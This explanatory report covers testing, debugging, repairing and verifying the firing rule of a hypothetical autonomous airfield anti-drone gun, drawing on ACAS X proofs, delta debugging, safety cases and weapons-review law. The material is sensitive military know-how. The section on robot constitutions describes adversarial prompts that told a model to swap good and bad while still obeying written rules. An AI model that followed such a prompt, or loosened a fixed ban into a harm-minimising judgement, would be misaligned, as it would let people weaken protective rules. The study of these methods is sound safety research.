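Searching for the most probable failure is useful when the conditions that cause failures arise by accident and when fixing a failure would make the system worse in some other way. In ACAS X, an earlier warning would prevent some collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres but would also produce more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues left the balance to the designers because such manoeuvres are extremely rare. The same reasoning applies at the airfield if raising the confidence threshold would fix a fault that occurs once in 100,000 interceptions.

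A search for the worst failure is better when an enemy chooses the conditions, or when the harm would be so great that nobody should rely on a guessed probability, as with the grandstand. It is also better when the failure is very easy to fix. If the gun can get a fresh population map in a second, engineers can require one before every shot without first working out how often an old map would get someone killed.

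The worst-case search needs limits on the enemy. With unlimited decoys and perfect jamming, the enemy could defeat any rule, and the search would return an unhelpful scenario. Testers can start with one drone and no jamming, then add capabilities one at a time until the gun fires at the light aircraft. If two decoys are enough to cause this, the rule needs urgent repair. If it takes 200 decoys and a jammer that no known enemy owns, engineers can probably fix the failure caused by a missed radar sweep first.

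## Revising the rule after a failure

When a search finds a scenario in which the gun fires wrongly, somebody still has to work out what to change. Engineers call this debugging, and researchers have studied it much less than testing. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found several surveys of how to test self-driving cars but none of how to debug them. They divide debugging into locating a fault, explaining it and repairing it. The methods published so far were developed for cars, lifts and robots, not weapons.

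### Reproducing and reducing the failure

Suppose the airfield gun has shot down a simulated light aircraft in a run that differed from an ordinary landing in eight ways: low sun, no identification signal, light rain, a low approach over the town, a flock of birds, a hobby drone nearby, an old population map and a crosswind. Engineers first repeat the run to see whether the gun fires again. They then look for the smallest set of these conditions that still makes it fire.

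Delta debugging automates this step. The algorithm, which *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* sets out, starts from one scenario that works and one that fails. It removes groups of differences and keeps any smaller version that still fails:

1. Run the first four conditions, with the other four back to normal. The gun still fires, so drop the other four.
2. Split the remaining four into two pairs and run each pair. The gun holds fire both times.
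3. Run each condition alone, then leave out one at a time. The gun fires when only the rain is missing, so drop the rain.
4. Leave out each of the last three in turn. The gun holds fire every time, so stop.

The low sun, the silent signal and the low approach remain. The search takes 12 different runs, while testing every combination of the eight conditions would take 256. But the algorithm never ran the last four conditions by themselves, so it would miss a separate fault that the birds and the hobby drone cause together.

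Delta debugging also assumes that a scenario always ends the same way, but many simulators give different results when the same scenario is repeated. If the gun fires in only 60% of identical runs, a single trial of a correct reduction has a 40% chance of not reproducing the failure, in which case the algorithm will wrongly keep a condition that doesn't matter. Running five trials cuts that risk to about 1%.

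In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) repeat the runs, sort the failures into types and accept a reduced test only if it reproduces the original type of failure. They tried this on software that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small wheeled robot. The reduced tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the full ones. Valle and colleagues suspect that a long run gives chance events more time to change the outcome.

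Sorting failures by type matters at the airfield too. If the algorithm removed the light aircraft, the gun might fire at the hobby drone instead, a wrongful shot with a different cause. Once engineers have reduced each failure, they can group those with the same remaining conditions. Four hundred wrongful shots might fall into two groups, one with an old map and an approaching crowd, and the other with low sun, a silent signal and a low approach.

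### Finding the part at fault

After a rerun with true values shows that a false input caused the shot, engineers can trace the input by correcting one part at a time. For the light aircraft, we assume that falling wreckage adds 0.04 expected deaths on the ground.

| What engineers correct | Confidence | Expected harm | Gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.04 | Fires |
| The classifier | 0 | 0.04 | Holds fire |
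| The harm estimate, to count two people who may be aboard | 0.96 | 0.12 | Holds fire |

Either correction prevents the shot, so the test does not identify a single fault. The new harm estimate works only because the classifier allowed a 4% chance that it was wrong. If the classifier had reported 0.99, the people aboard would add 0.02 instead of 0.08, bringing the total to 0.06, and the gun would fire. Fixing the classifier is therefore more urgent.

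*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this kind of substitution works on self-driving software. The tool attributes a collision to one module if only that module made an error in the last half second. Rerunning each collision with the true values in place of that module's output prevented about 89% of the collisions attributed to perception and 89% of those attributed to predicting other cars' movements.

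The figure for planning and control was 100%, but this is much weaker evidence because the team had no perfect planner to substitute. It used immediate braking instead, which can prevent a collision whatever caused it. The equivalent for a gun is to hold fire, which prevents every wrongful shot without identifying the cause of any. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) avoids this problem by idealising everything except the planner. If the car still breaks a traffic rule, the planner is at fault.

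Often no single part causes a failure. Of 363 collisions found by two earlier search tools, Wang and colleagues could attribute only 126 to one module. The repair may still be small. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, in which failures often spanned several components even when the fix was in one file.

### Choosing a remedy

The quickest fix is to change a threshold. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.97 stops the shot at the light aircraft, but it also stops every correct shot at 0.95 or 0.96, and a slightly lower sun might raise the aircraft's score to 0.98. Changing a threshold also cannot supply a condition that the rule lacks. A missing condition was probably why the REBAR drone marked targets near bystanders.

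Engineers can add the missing condition to the rule. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write new rules for a self-driving car from records of a violation and the near miss just before it. Each rule has a trigger and an action, and can have conditions and an end point. For example, one rule makes the car plan for a speed of 30 km/h when it enters a junction on a green light with an obstacle within 20 metres. The rule ends when the car leaves the junction. Each repair cost about $0.08 and took less than 15 minutes of analysis.

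The format would suit an engagement rule because an officer could read it. The airfield's new condition might be that the gun may fire only if a second sensor of a different kind agrees, whenever a track has no identification signal and the camera is pointing within ten degrees of the sun. The British inquiry called for a similar change to Patriot, with narrower missile criteria.

Sometimes it is better to correct the estimate the rule uses. In the failure with the old population map, the estimate is too low by up to 0.05 expected deaths for each minute of the map's age as the crowd approaches. Requiring the map to be no more than one minute old would not be enough. With the crowd at 390 metres, the true figure is 0.11, but the estimate from a one-minute-old map is 0.06, and the gun fires. If the software adds 0.05 for each minute of age, the estimate becomes 0.11 and the gun holds fire.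 But the software adds the same amount when the crowd is walking away, so the gun will let through some drones it could safely have stopped.

Commanders can also narrow where or when the gun fires automatically, for example by switching automatic fire off on the western approach for an hour before sunset. This needs no new software and can start the same day. But an enemy who notices the gap could attack during that hour.

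### Returning the decision to a person

A person can take over the decision only if there is time to make it:

time to decide = (detection distance − last distance at which the gun can stop the drone) ÷ speed − time the equipment needs

Suppose the radar detects a drone at 3,000 metres, the gun must hit it before it comes within 300 metres, and the classifier and gun together need 13 seconds. At 50 metres per second, the operator has 41 seconds to decide. At 150 metres per second, the operator has five seconds, the minimum that ARI wants Congress to require. An operator who needs 12 seconds to check the camera and decide can handle a drone flying at up to 108 metres per second.

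Several drones arriving together use up the operator's available time even when they are slow. If four arrive at 50 metres per second, the operator finishes the third after 36 seconds but would need 48 seconds to finish all four. A radar that detected drones at 6,000 metres would help far more than a faster operator, raising the time available for the fast drone from five seconds to 25.

Engineers also have to specify what happens if the operator doesn't answer. If the gun fires by default, a busy operator has no more control than before. If it holds fire by default, an enemy can get a drone through by sending enough decoys to keep the operator busy.

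### Misses against wrongful shots

Suppose 100,000 tracks pass the airfield and 100 of them are hostile. Engineers compare the old confidence threshold of 0.95, a threshold of 0.99, and a rule that keeps 0.95 but requires a second sensor to agree on every track. The counts are invented and include every track at or above the threshold.

| Rule | Hostile tracks fired on | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks fired on |
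|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 999 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.95 and a second sensor | 90 | 10 | 100 |

On these counts, the second sensor is better than the higher threshold of 0.99, or "dominates" it in engineering terms, because it stops ten more hostile drones with the same number of wrongful shots.

That depends on the sensor working. If the sensor is out of action a tenth of the time and the gun holds fire during outages, the gun fires on 81 hostile and 90 harmless tracks, which is still better than the 80 and 100 under the higher threshold. If the sensor is out of action a fifth of the time, the figures fall to 72 and 80, and the higher threshold stops more drones.

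Requiring the second sensor prevents 899 wrongful shots but lets through five more hostile drones. If each of those drones kills one person on average, the change saves lives overall only if wrongful shots kill more than about one person per 180 shots. When nearly all the harmless tracks are birds over open fields, the old rule may lead to fewer deaths. If one in 100 is a light aircraft with two people aboard, the 899 shots would kill about 18 people.

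Engineers can estimate all of these quantities, but they cannot calculate whether the death of a soldier on the base should count the same as the death of a passenger, or whether killing someone by mistake is worse than failing to stop an enemy from killing someone. A commander has to decide both questions, within the law. The old rule would be hard to defend whatever the answer to the first, because more than nine in ten of its shots would be at harmless objects.

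### Repairs that fit only the failures found

A repair can remove every known failure without correcting the underlying fault. Suppose the search found that the gun fires on a light aircraft approaching from the west below 200 metres when the sun is less than five degrees above the horizon. An engineer could add a condition that blocks the shot in exactly those circumstances. The gun would then pass the old test but still shoot down the same aircraft with the sun at six degrees.

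Shaw and colleagues warn that automated repair can produce code so specialised to its tests that it causes new faults elsewhere. Changes to settings can also be too specialised. *ROCAS* (2024), a method that traces driving accidents to their causes, lists the same braking threshold for two accidents, raised from 0.10 to 0.20 for the first and to 0.90 for the second. An engineer who knew only about the first accident might have stopped at 0.20.

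Engineers can guard against an overly narrow repair by holding back some of the failures while they write it. Suppose they have 60 failures and use 40. A narrow patch might fix all 40 but only six of the 20 held back, while the general condition about glare fixes 37 of the 40 and 18 of the 20. The patch would look better if the engineers tested only on the first 40. Failures with the same cause should stay in the same set, because a patch will also fix any near-copies of the 40 that end up among the 20. Once the engineers have used the held-back failures to improve the repair, they need new ones to test it.

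A condition based on the cause of a failure, such as "the camera is facing the sun," is more general than one based on where the failure occurred, such as "the aircraft is coming from the west." The more general condition covers approaches the search never tried, but it blocks more correct shots, so engineers also have to rerun scenarios that the old rule passed. *ADReFT* (2025), on repairing self-driving cars' decisions, reports the share of previously successful scenarios in which a repair causes a new violation.

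For a gun, the share of previously passed scenarios that a repair breaks should be calculated separately for harmless and hostile tracks. If 1,900 of 2,000 passed scenarios involve harmless tracks and 100 involve hostile drones, a repair that makes the gun miss eight of the drones breaks only 0.4% of all the scenarios, but 8% of those in which the gun should fire.

The last safeguard is to run a new search against the revised rule, because the old failures cluster around the old rule's weaknesses and the revision may have created others. If the revision requires a second sensor, for example, the search should look for conditions that mislead both sensors at once and for ways to blind one so that the gun never fires.

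### Rules that a language model amends

Language models can also invent counterexamples and amend a rule without a simulator. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tried this at Google DeepMind on what they call robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary English that a model reads before it judges an instruction. Their "auto-amending" method has three steps:

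1. A language model reads a rule and invents a situation that breaks it.
2. The model amends the rule to cover that situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no further counterexample.

In one example, the model starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human. It generates a scenario in which a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because cutting the patient would injure them. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

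The team measured how often a model using the rules agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. The questions came from the team's own test set, ASIMOV, which is separate from DARPA's programme of the same name. In an adversarial version, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the written rules. The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

| Rules | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
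|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same after 5 rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| The same after 10 rounds | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The same after 10 rounds | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

Five rounds of amendment raised the generated rules' average from 68.7% to 80.6%, with most of the gain on the adversarial questions. On the normal questions, the model scored only about three points higher with the amended rules than with no rules, and that comparison is inexact because the model without rules answered a differently worded question. Five more rounds doubled the rules' length and added less than one point. Amending Asimov's laws made them worse, so amending a rule to cover more cases does not reliably improve it.

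The highest average, 84.3%, came from a set of rules almost 300,000 characters long, which no officer could check before a mission. It was the best of 339 sets, so part of its lead may be luck. Sermanet and colleagues also found that amended rules tended to become general and to resemble one another. The researchers leave detecting conflicts between rules to future work. They want people to review every set, and they wrote theirs for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

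The method's rules came from scenes in homes and offices, a very different setting from weapons engagement. Its score measures agreement with people's opinions, not deaths or wrongful shots. A language model also has to interpret the rules each time, whereas the airfield gun compares numbers. The loop does not estimate how likely an invented situation is or run it to see what the robot would do.

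The surgery example also shows a particular danger for weapons. The amendment replaced a flat prohibition with a judgement about the least harm. The same change to a ban on striking hospitals would permit some of the strikes the ban exists to prevent. It would be safer to keep the invented situations and discard the amendments. For example, a model might suggest the festival crowd, and engineers could build it in a simulator.

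### AutonomyLens

*AutonomyLens* describes a loop for testing civil drones in simulation. A developer states a goal, such as following a missing person through a forested canyon in changing wind. A language model drafts the scenario, and a software agent converts it for a simulator and runs it. The model then compares the drone's log with a record of the wind, satellite signals and other conditions. If the drone lost the person near dense trees during a gust, the model suggests an explanation and proposes new scenarios, such as a stronger gust or an earlier loss of signal.

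The loop revises the scenarios and tests but not the drone's decision rule. Engineers using it on an engagement rule would have to change the rule themselves between rounds.

The loop has no measured benefit yet, because the paper presents an early design and reports no experiments. The paper's figure of a 50% to 80% cut in testing effort comes from initial interviews with practitioners. The paper does not specify when the loop should stop, and it warns that without a good way to choose the next test, the loop could lead to wasteful repetition.

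The other main concern in the paper is that a language model may give a confident but wrong explanation of a failure with several causes. The paper recommends tying each explanation to particular moments and signals in the log, and proposing follow-up tests that could prove it wrong. At the airfield, if the model attributed the shot at the light aircraft to glare, engineers could raise the sun without changing anything else and check whether the classifier's score fell.

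## Verifying the revised rule

A repair can fix every known failure and still cause new ones. TCAS, like the airfield gun, decides by if-then rules. Katz and colleagues note that changing one TCAS rule or parameter can alter its collision risk and alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. Even small changes therefore need extensive analysis. Engineers can compare the new version with the old one, measure how often the new version fails, or prove that it can never do certain things.

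### Comparing the new version with the old

Regression testing checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Engineers keep every recorded failure, along with the random seeds that reproduce it, and rerun them all after each change. This cannot reveal a failure that nobody has recorded. At the airfield, it would catch the error if an engineer later relaxed the glare condition to stop more drones and the system again fired at the light aircraft.

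Even a stricter rule can cause new failures. Suppose that under the old rule, the gun fires when a drone is 19 seconds away, and the wreckage falls in a field. Under the revised rule, the gun waits for a second sensor to agree. By then the drone is ten seconds away, and the wreckage would fall on a road. An outdated population map shows the road as empty, so the gun fires with a true expected harm of 0.30. At any given moment the new condition can only block a shot, but here blocking a harmless shot led to a worse one nine seconds later.

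Testers could look for such cases by running random scenarios on both versions, but very few would produce different results. They could also search for failures of the new version and replay each one on the old version. That search would waste many runs on failures that both versions share.

Differential adaptive stress testing looks for the difference directly. Lee and colleagues built it by extending their search for the most probable failure to two simulators:

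1. Set up two copies of the simulator that are identical except that one contains the new version and the other the old.
2. At each time step, give both copies the same random seed. They receive the same disturbances for as long as the two versions behave alike.
3. When the versions diverge, let each simulator continue from its own state. The same seed can now produce different disturbances in each.
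4. At the end, combine both results into one reward and use it to choose the seeds for the next run.

The reward is

(new version's result) − (old version's result) + (log-probabilities of the disturbances in both),

where a failure counts as a fixed bonus and a safe run counts as minus its miss distance. With a bonus of 1,000, and before adding the log-probabilities, four possible runs score as follows:

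| New version | Old version | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Safe by 300 feet | 1,000 + 300 = 1,300 |
| Fails | Fails | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
| Safe by 50 feet | Safe by 300 feet | −50 + 300 = 250 |
| Safe by 50 feet | Fails | −50 − 1,000 = −1,050 |

The bonus has to be larger than any miss distance the simulator can produce. If the old version were safe by 3,000 feet and the new one by 50, the reward would be 2,950, and with too small a bonus the search would rank that harmless run above a real failure of the new version.

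Lee's team used the method to compare a prototype of ACAS X with TCAS. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each, for a total of 27,000. They then swapped the two systems and searched again.

| Search | Near collisions found | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

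In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards another that was flying level. ACAS X was too late in telling the climbing aircraft to level off, whereas TCAS had warned both pilots earlier. The failure came from the trade-off between warning early and avoiding unnecessary alerts. In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same height. Each instruction took effect several seconds late, after the aircraft had crossed in height. They crossed three times before the near collision.

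The counts show that a system can be safer overall and still fail where its predecessor did not. They do not measure how much safer ACAS X is, because the search chose the paths and several came from the same starting position. Lee's team judged all 28 cases to be rare in practice. The third step also weakens the comparison. Once the two simulations diverge, one version may fail only because it drew worse disturbances, so testers should rerun each case where the outcomes differ, using the same disturbances for both versions.

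### Measuring how often the new version fails

Statistical testing draws scenarios at random, in the proportions expected in use, and counts failures. Even a series of tests without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose the rule fails with probability p in each run. The probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this to 5%:

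1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3.
4. p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no failures in 3,000 runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rule fails less than about once in 1,000 runs. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test series in 20 would finish without a failure. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure. At a minute each, that is almost six years on one computer or three weeks on 100. A single failure among 3,000 runs raises the limit to about one in 630.

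The limit applies only to the mix of scenarios that the testers sampled. At the airfield, 3,000 random tracks would include about three hostile drones. Even if the gun stopped all three, its miss rate could be as high as 63% by the exact formula in the first line. Testers need a separate series of hostile tracks to measure misses.

Studies at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which Lee and colleagues cite, show how much the mix matters. They ran the same versions of TCAS and ACAS X on three sets of simulated encounters:

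| Encounters in the set | TCAS, near collisions per 10,000 | ACAS X, near collisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS X did better on all three sets of encounters, which is strong evidence that it is an improvement. But its failure rate was more than 100 times higher on the third set than on the first, so a failure rate means very little unless the set of encounters is also given.

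The 3 ÷ n limit does not apply to scenarios that a search picked. Multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times is valid only if every run is independent and has the same chance of failing as a situation in real use. A search chooses each scenario based on earlier results. It may spend 3,000 runs on one kind of scenario, such as crowds too far away to be hurt, and find no failures. It may also find 400 failures in 1,000 runs of a rule that hardly ever fails in practice.

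The count also has to start again after each revision, because the earlier runs tested a different rule. Suppose a rule has 50 separate faults, each of which causes a failure in one run in 5,000, so the rule fails about once in 100 runs. In 3,000 random runs, about 23 of the faults will appear at least once. Even if engineers repair all 23 perfectly, the rule will still fail about once in 185 runs. Counting the 3,000 runs as clean because every failure in them had been fixed would give a false limit of one in 1,000. Starting again requires a full new series of runs, so engineers have good reason to make several repairs before each one.

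### The ACAS X proofs

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds in every state of a model, including states that no test would reach. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues applied it to ACAS X while the system was being developed. ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores that was too large to verify directly, so the team worked out a safe region for each instruction, meaning the positions and speeds from which following it cannot lead to a near collision.

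A pilot in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the model, the aircraft must accelerate upward at no less than a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft reaches its climb rate within about three seconds, and from then on it has gained at least 25t − 39 feet after t seconds. It is therefore at least 100 feet above its original height after 5.6 seconds. A near collision requires the two aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally, so if an oncoming aircraft at the original height is closing at 800 feet per second, the instruction is safe if given when they are at least about 5,000 feet apart.

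The proof uses symbols in place of these numbers, so it covers every combination of speed, height and distance in the model. It shows that no near collision can happen if each instruction satisfies the condition for its safe region. A computer program called KeYmaera checked the proof. The result depends on four main assumptions:

- the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly;
- the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed;
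- the pilot's own aircraft does not turn;
- the pilot starts to obey within a set time and accelerates at least as hard as the model requires.

The team then compared the safe regions with ACAS X's advice at all 648.6 billion points in the table. Assuming a three-second delay before the pilot responds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points, where the table gave an instruction outside its safe region although a safe one was available. The other 97.7% include positions from which no instruction could satisfy the condition, so not all of them were safe.

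Many of the counterexamples were false alarms because, in the model, the pilot followed the first instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for one later correction to the instruction. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

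Some of the original counterexamples exposed real faults. In one, an aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet away horizontally and 600 feet higher, is descending at 25 feet per second. They are closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. If both carry on, they will pass 560 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X tells its pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off after gaining about 68 feet, the other descends 500 feet, and they pass only about 32 feet apart unless a later instruction changes their paths.

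The ACAS X developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and were already working on it. The 2015 paper traces a similar case to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then set out to improve. They also turned many of the counterexamples into simulation tests, so the attempted proof supplied scenarios that a search might have missed.

The theorem is about the safe regions, not ACAS X as a whole. In flight, the system calculates scores for positions between the table's points, and an instruction can score best there even if it is not best at any neighbouring point. The comparison did not cover those positions, and Jeannin and colleagues call it a "(thorough) test" of the tables, not a verification. The comparison also left out the corrections ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft.

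Later work relaxed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proves that, under stated conditions, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision whatever the other does. One condition is that the other aircraft's acceleration stays within a limit, since no manoeuvre can reliably escape a more agile aircraft. This approach suits an enemy drone better than a model of straight flight does. However, it proves only that a safe manoeuvre exists, not that the system will recommend it.

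Proofs can take less work to update than random tests. The original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for generating the formula for a safe region automatically. Because the safe regions do not depend on any one version of the table, engineers can keep the proof after a revision and repeat only the comparison, which took about eight days on ten machines for the 2016 paper. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety proof over when someone rewrites the formula for the safe region in a different form.

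### What could be proved about the airfield rule

Engineers could prove that the airfield gun never fires automatically when reported harm exceeds 0.1. The proof needs three facts about the program:

1. Only one instruction can start an automatic shot.
2. The program reaches that instruction only if reported harm is at most 0.1.
3. The harm estimate cannot change between the check and the shot.

Each could turn out to be false. A maintenance mode might contain another way to fire. The estimate might rise from 0.09 to 0.12 in the half second before the gun responds. The second fact can fail because of how the check is written:

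```
Version A: if harm > 0.1, hold fire; otherwise continue
Version B: if harm <= 0.1, continue; otherwise hold fire
```

The two versions differ when the harm estimate is missing, although they look equivalent. Many programs store a missing result as the special value "not a number", for which every such comparison is false. Version A would then continue towards a shot, while version B would hold fire. A proof attempt would find this difference even if no simulated run had lost its harm estimate.

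Engineers could also prove a limit on true harm if they accepted some assumptions about the world. In the revised rule, the software adds 0.05 expected deaths to its estimate for each minute of the population map's age. Suppose the map was correct when it was made, the crowd walks at no more than 50 metres a minute, and expected harm rises by at most 0.1 for every 100 metres the crowd comes closer. Then true harm can rise above the map's figure by at most 0.05 a minute, which is the amount the software adds. If the corrected estimate is at most 0.1, so is the true harm.

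This verification covers every crowd position and every map age, which no number of simulated runs could do. But if the crowd is cycling at 150 metres a minute, the true harm could be 0.20 when a one-minute-old map gives an estimate of 0.05. The rule would raise that estimate only to 0.10, and the gun would fire.

A proof about the program cannot show that the map was correct or that people walk at the assumed speed. Someone has to check both by taking measurements in the town. Proving that the gun never fires at a light aircraft would be harder still. Engineers could not even state that property without a mathematical description of everything a light aircraft can look like to the camera, in any light and from any angle.

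### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The methods described here come from work on cars and robots, not weapons. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a method that uses language models to generate unusual situations for autonomous systems. The method runs these situations in simulation and groups the results by the conditions that trigger failures, so that a safety case can trace each failure to its cause.

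The verification approach draws on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that sorts scenarios by whether they are known to engineers and whether they are safe. Verification deals with known hazards, and validation looks for unknown ones. The standard also covers the remaining risk, which developers should keep reducing until the drawbacks of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefits. For a gun, those drawbacks include hostile drones that a safer rule would let through.

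A safety case for the revised airfield rule might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The gun never fires automatically when the corrected harm estimate exceeds 0.1 | Proof about the program | Someone changes the program after the proof |
| True harm does not exceed the corrected estimate | Proof, plus measurements of crowd speed and map accuracy | A cycle race, or a map that was wrong from the start |
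| The repair has not introduced likely new failures | Old failures rerun, and differential searches for new wrongful shots and new misses | A failure that the searches did not reach |
| The gun fires wrongly in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary encounters | 3,000 random runs without a wrongful shot | A simulator or traffic model that does not match the airfield |

Setting out the argument this way exposes shared weaknesses. If the differential searches and the random runs use the same simulator and it renders glare wrongly, both can miss the same failure. Their agreement is then weaker evidence, and some live trials with the real camera would provide more evidence than another 3,000 simulated runs. The table also contains no evidence that 0.1 is the right limit. A commander has to justify that limit separately, and the safety case should record who did so and when.

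### Monitoring in use

Real interceptions are too rare to establish a low failure rate. After 60 interceptions without a wrongful shot, the 3 ÷ n limit on that rate is still 5%. But engineers can learn from every track, including those the gun never fires at. Suppose that in testing 1% of harmless tracks scored 0.95 or higher. If 2,000 harmless tracks pass in a week, about 20 should score that high. If 60 do, something has changed, perhaps because a lens is dirty or a new type of aircraft has appeared, and engineers can investigate before the gun fires at a harmless target.

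Monitoring can also check a proof's assumptions while the system is running. Jeannin and colleagues suggest checking that each ACAS X instruction is within its safe region before it reaches the pilot, and replacing it if it isn't. The crew of the Gettysburg had no warning of this kind, but at the airfield a small separate program could block automatic fire when the map is too old, the crowd is moving faster than 50 metres a minute, or the identification replies do not match the radar tracks.

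ACAS X can replace a bad instruction with a better one, but the airfield monitor can only stop the gun, and if the drone is hostile, that lets it through. An enemy who learned what triggers the monitor could set it off, for example by jamming the identification signal. The monitor is therefore part of the system under test, and adding one means repeating the differential search and restarting the count of random runs.

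## What law and policy require when a rule fails or changes

Once engineers have repaired and verified the airfield rule, somebody has to decide whether the gun may fire automatically again. Law and policy provide for several reviews, but most start when a state acquires or changes a weapon. If a search finds a fault that the weapon has always had, it is much less clear who has to act. The commander using the gun then has the clearest duty, which is to take feasible precautions based on the available information. A commander who knows that the gun fires at light aircraft in low sun could hardly justify leaving it on automatic at sunset.

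### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can attach conditions for commanders to follow, such as a ban on automatic fire over a town. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026).

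The article does not mention changes to a weapon that a state already uses. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), an Asser Institute paper, collects the tests that states and lawyers have added for such changes. Britain reviews a weapon again after any change in its use or capability, and Australia does so after adaptations and modifications. The legal scholar William Boothby would require a new review after an upgrade that changes the weapon's combat performance.

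A new confidence threshold would probably meet all three tests, because it changes how many hostile drones the gun stops and how many harmless tracks it fires on. Fixing the rounding error that let the gun fire at 0.946 requires retesting, but the case for a new legal review is weaker because the fix makes the gun do what the reviewers thought they had approved.

Retraining the classifier is harder to judge, because it makes many tiny changes to the numbers inside the program. Kwik thinks lawyers often overstate this concern, since altering individual numbers doesn't fundamentally change how a program behaves. But Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to the training data can shift behaviour significantly. Engineers can measure the shift by running the old and new versions on the same scenarios, so a state could require a new review whenever they differ on more than an agreed share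 of shots.

Belgium's test is the broadest of those Kwik quotes. Belgium re-evaluates a weapon if relevant information becomes available after the legal review, and that information could include a failure found by a search. But few states publish how they conduct reviews, so it is difficult to know how often any of these tests leads to a second review.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. Its stated aim was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", according to FAS's *Weapons autonomy*. The directive listed causes of such failures, including human error, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the January 2023 version left the core of the policy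 unchanged and that the department requires extensive testing and reviews before approving a weapon.

Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 version also covers variants of a weapon they have already approved. As Kwik quotes it, a variant needs both reviews again if any of five things differs so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it:

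- the system's algorithms;
- its intended missions;
- the environments where it is meant to operate;
- its intended targets;
- the countermeasures expected from an enemy.

This is broader than a test based only on the software. Suppose the army moves the airfield gun from a base where one track in ten is hostile to one where one in 1,000 is. The software is identical, but a track reported at 0.95 is now far less likely to be hostile. Officials should treat that as a substantially different environment. The directive lets them decide what is substantial and gives no figure for how far a threshold can move.

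The airfield gun might not need the senior reviews. Since 2012 the directive has exempted supervised weapons that defend manned bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. These weapons still need testing and a legal review, but they can skip the senior reviews even though they are the kind most likely to fire without a human decision on each target.

### Whether the directive still stands

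In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) takes the order to imply that the department would reassess earlier restraints. The order did not repeal Directive 3000.09.

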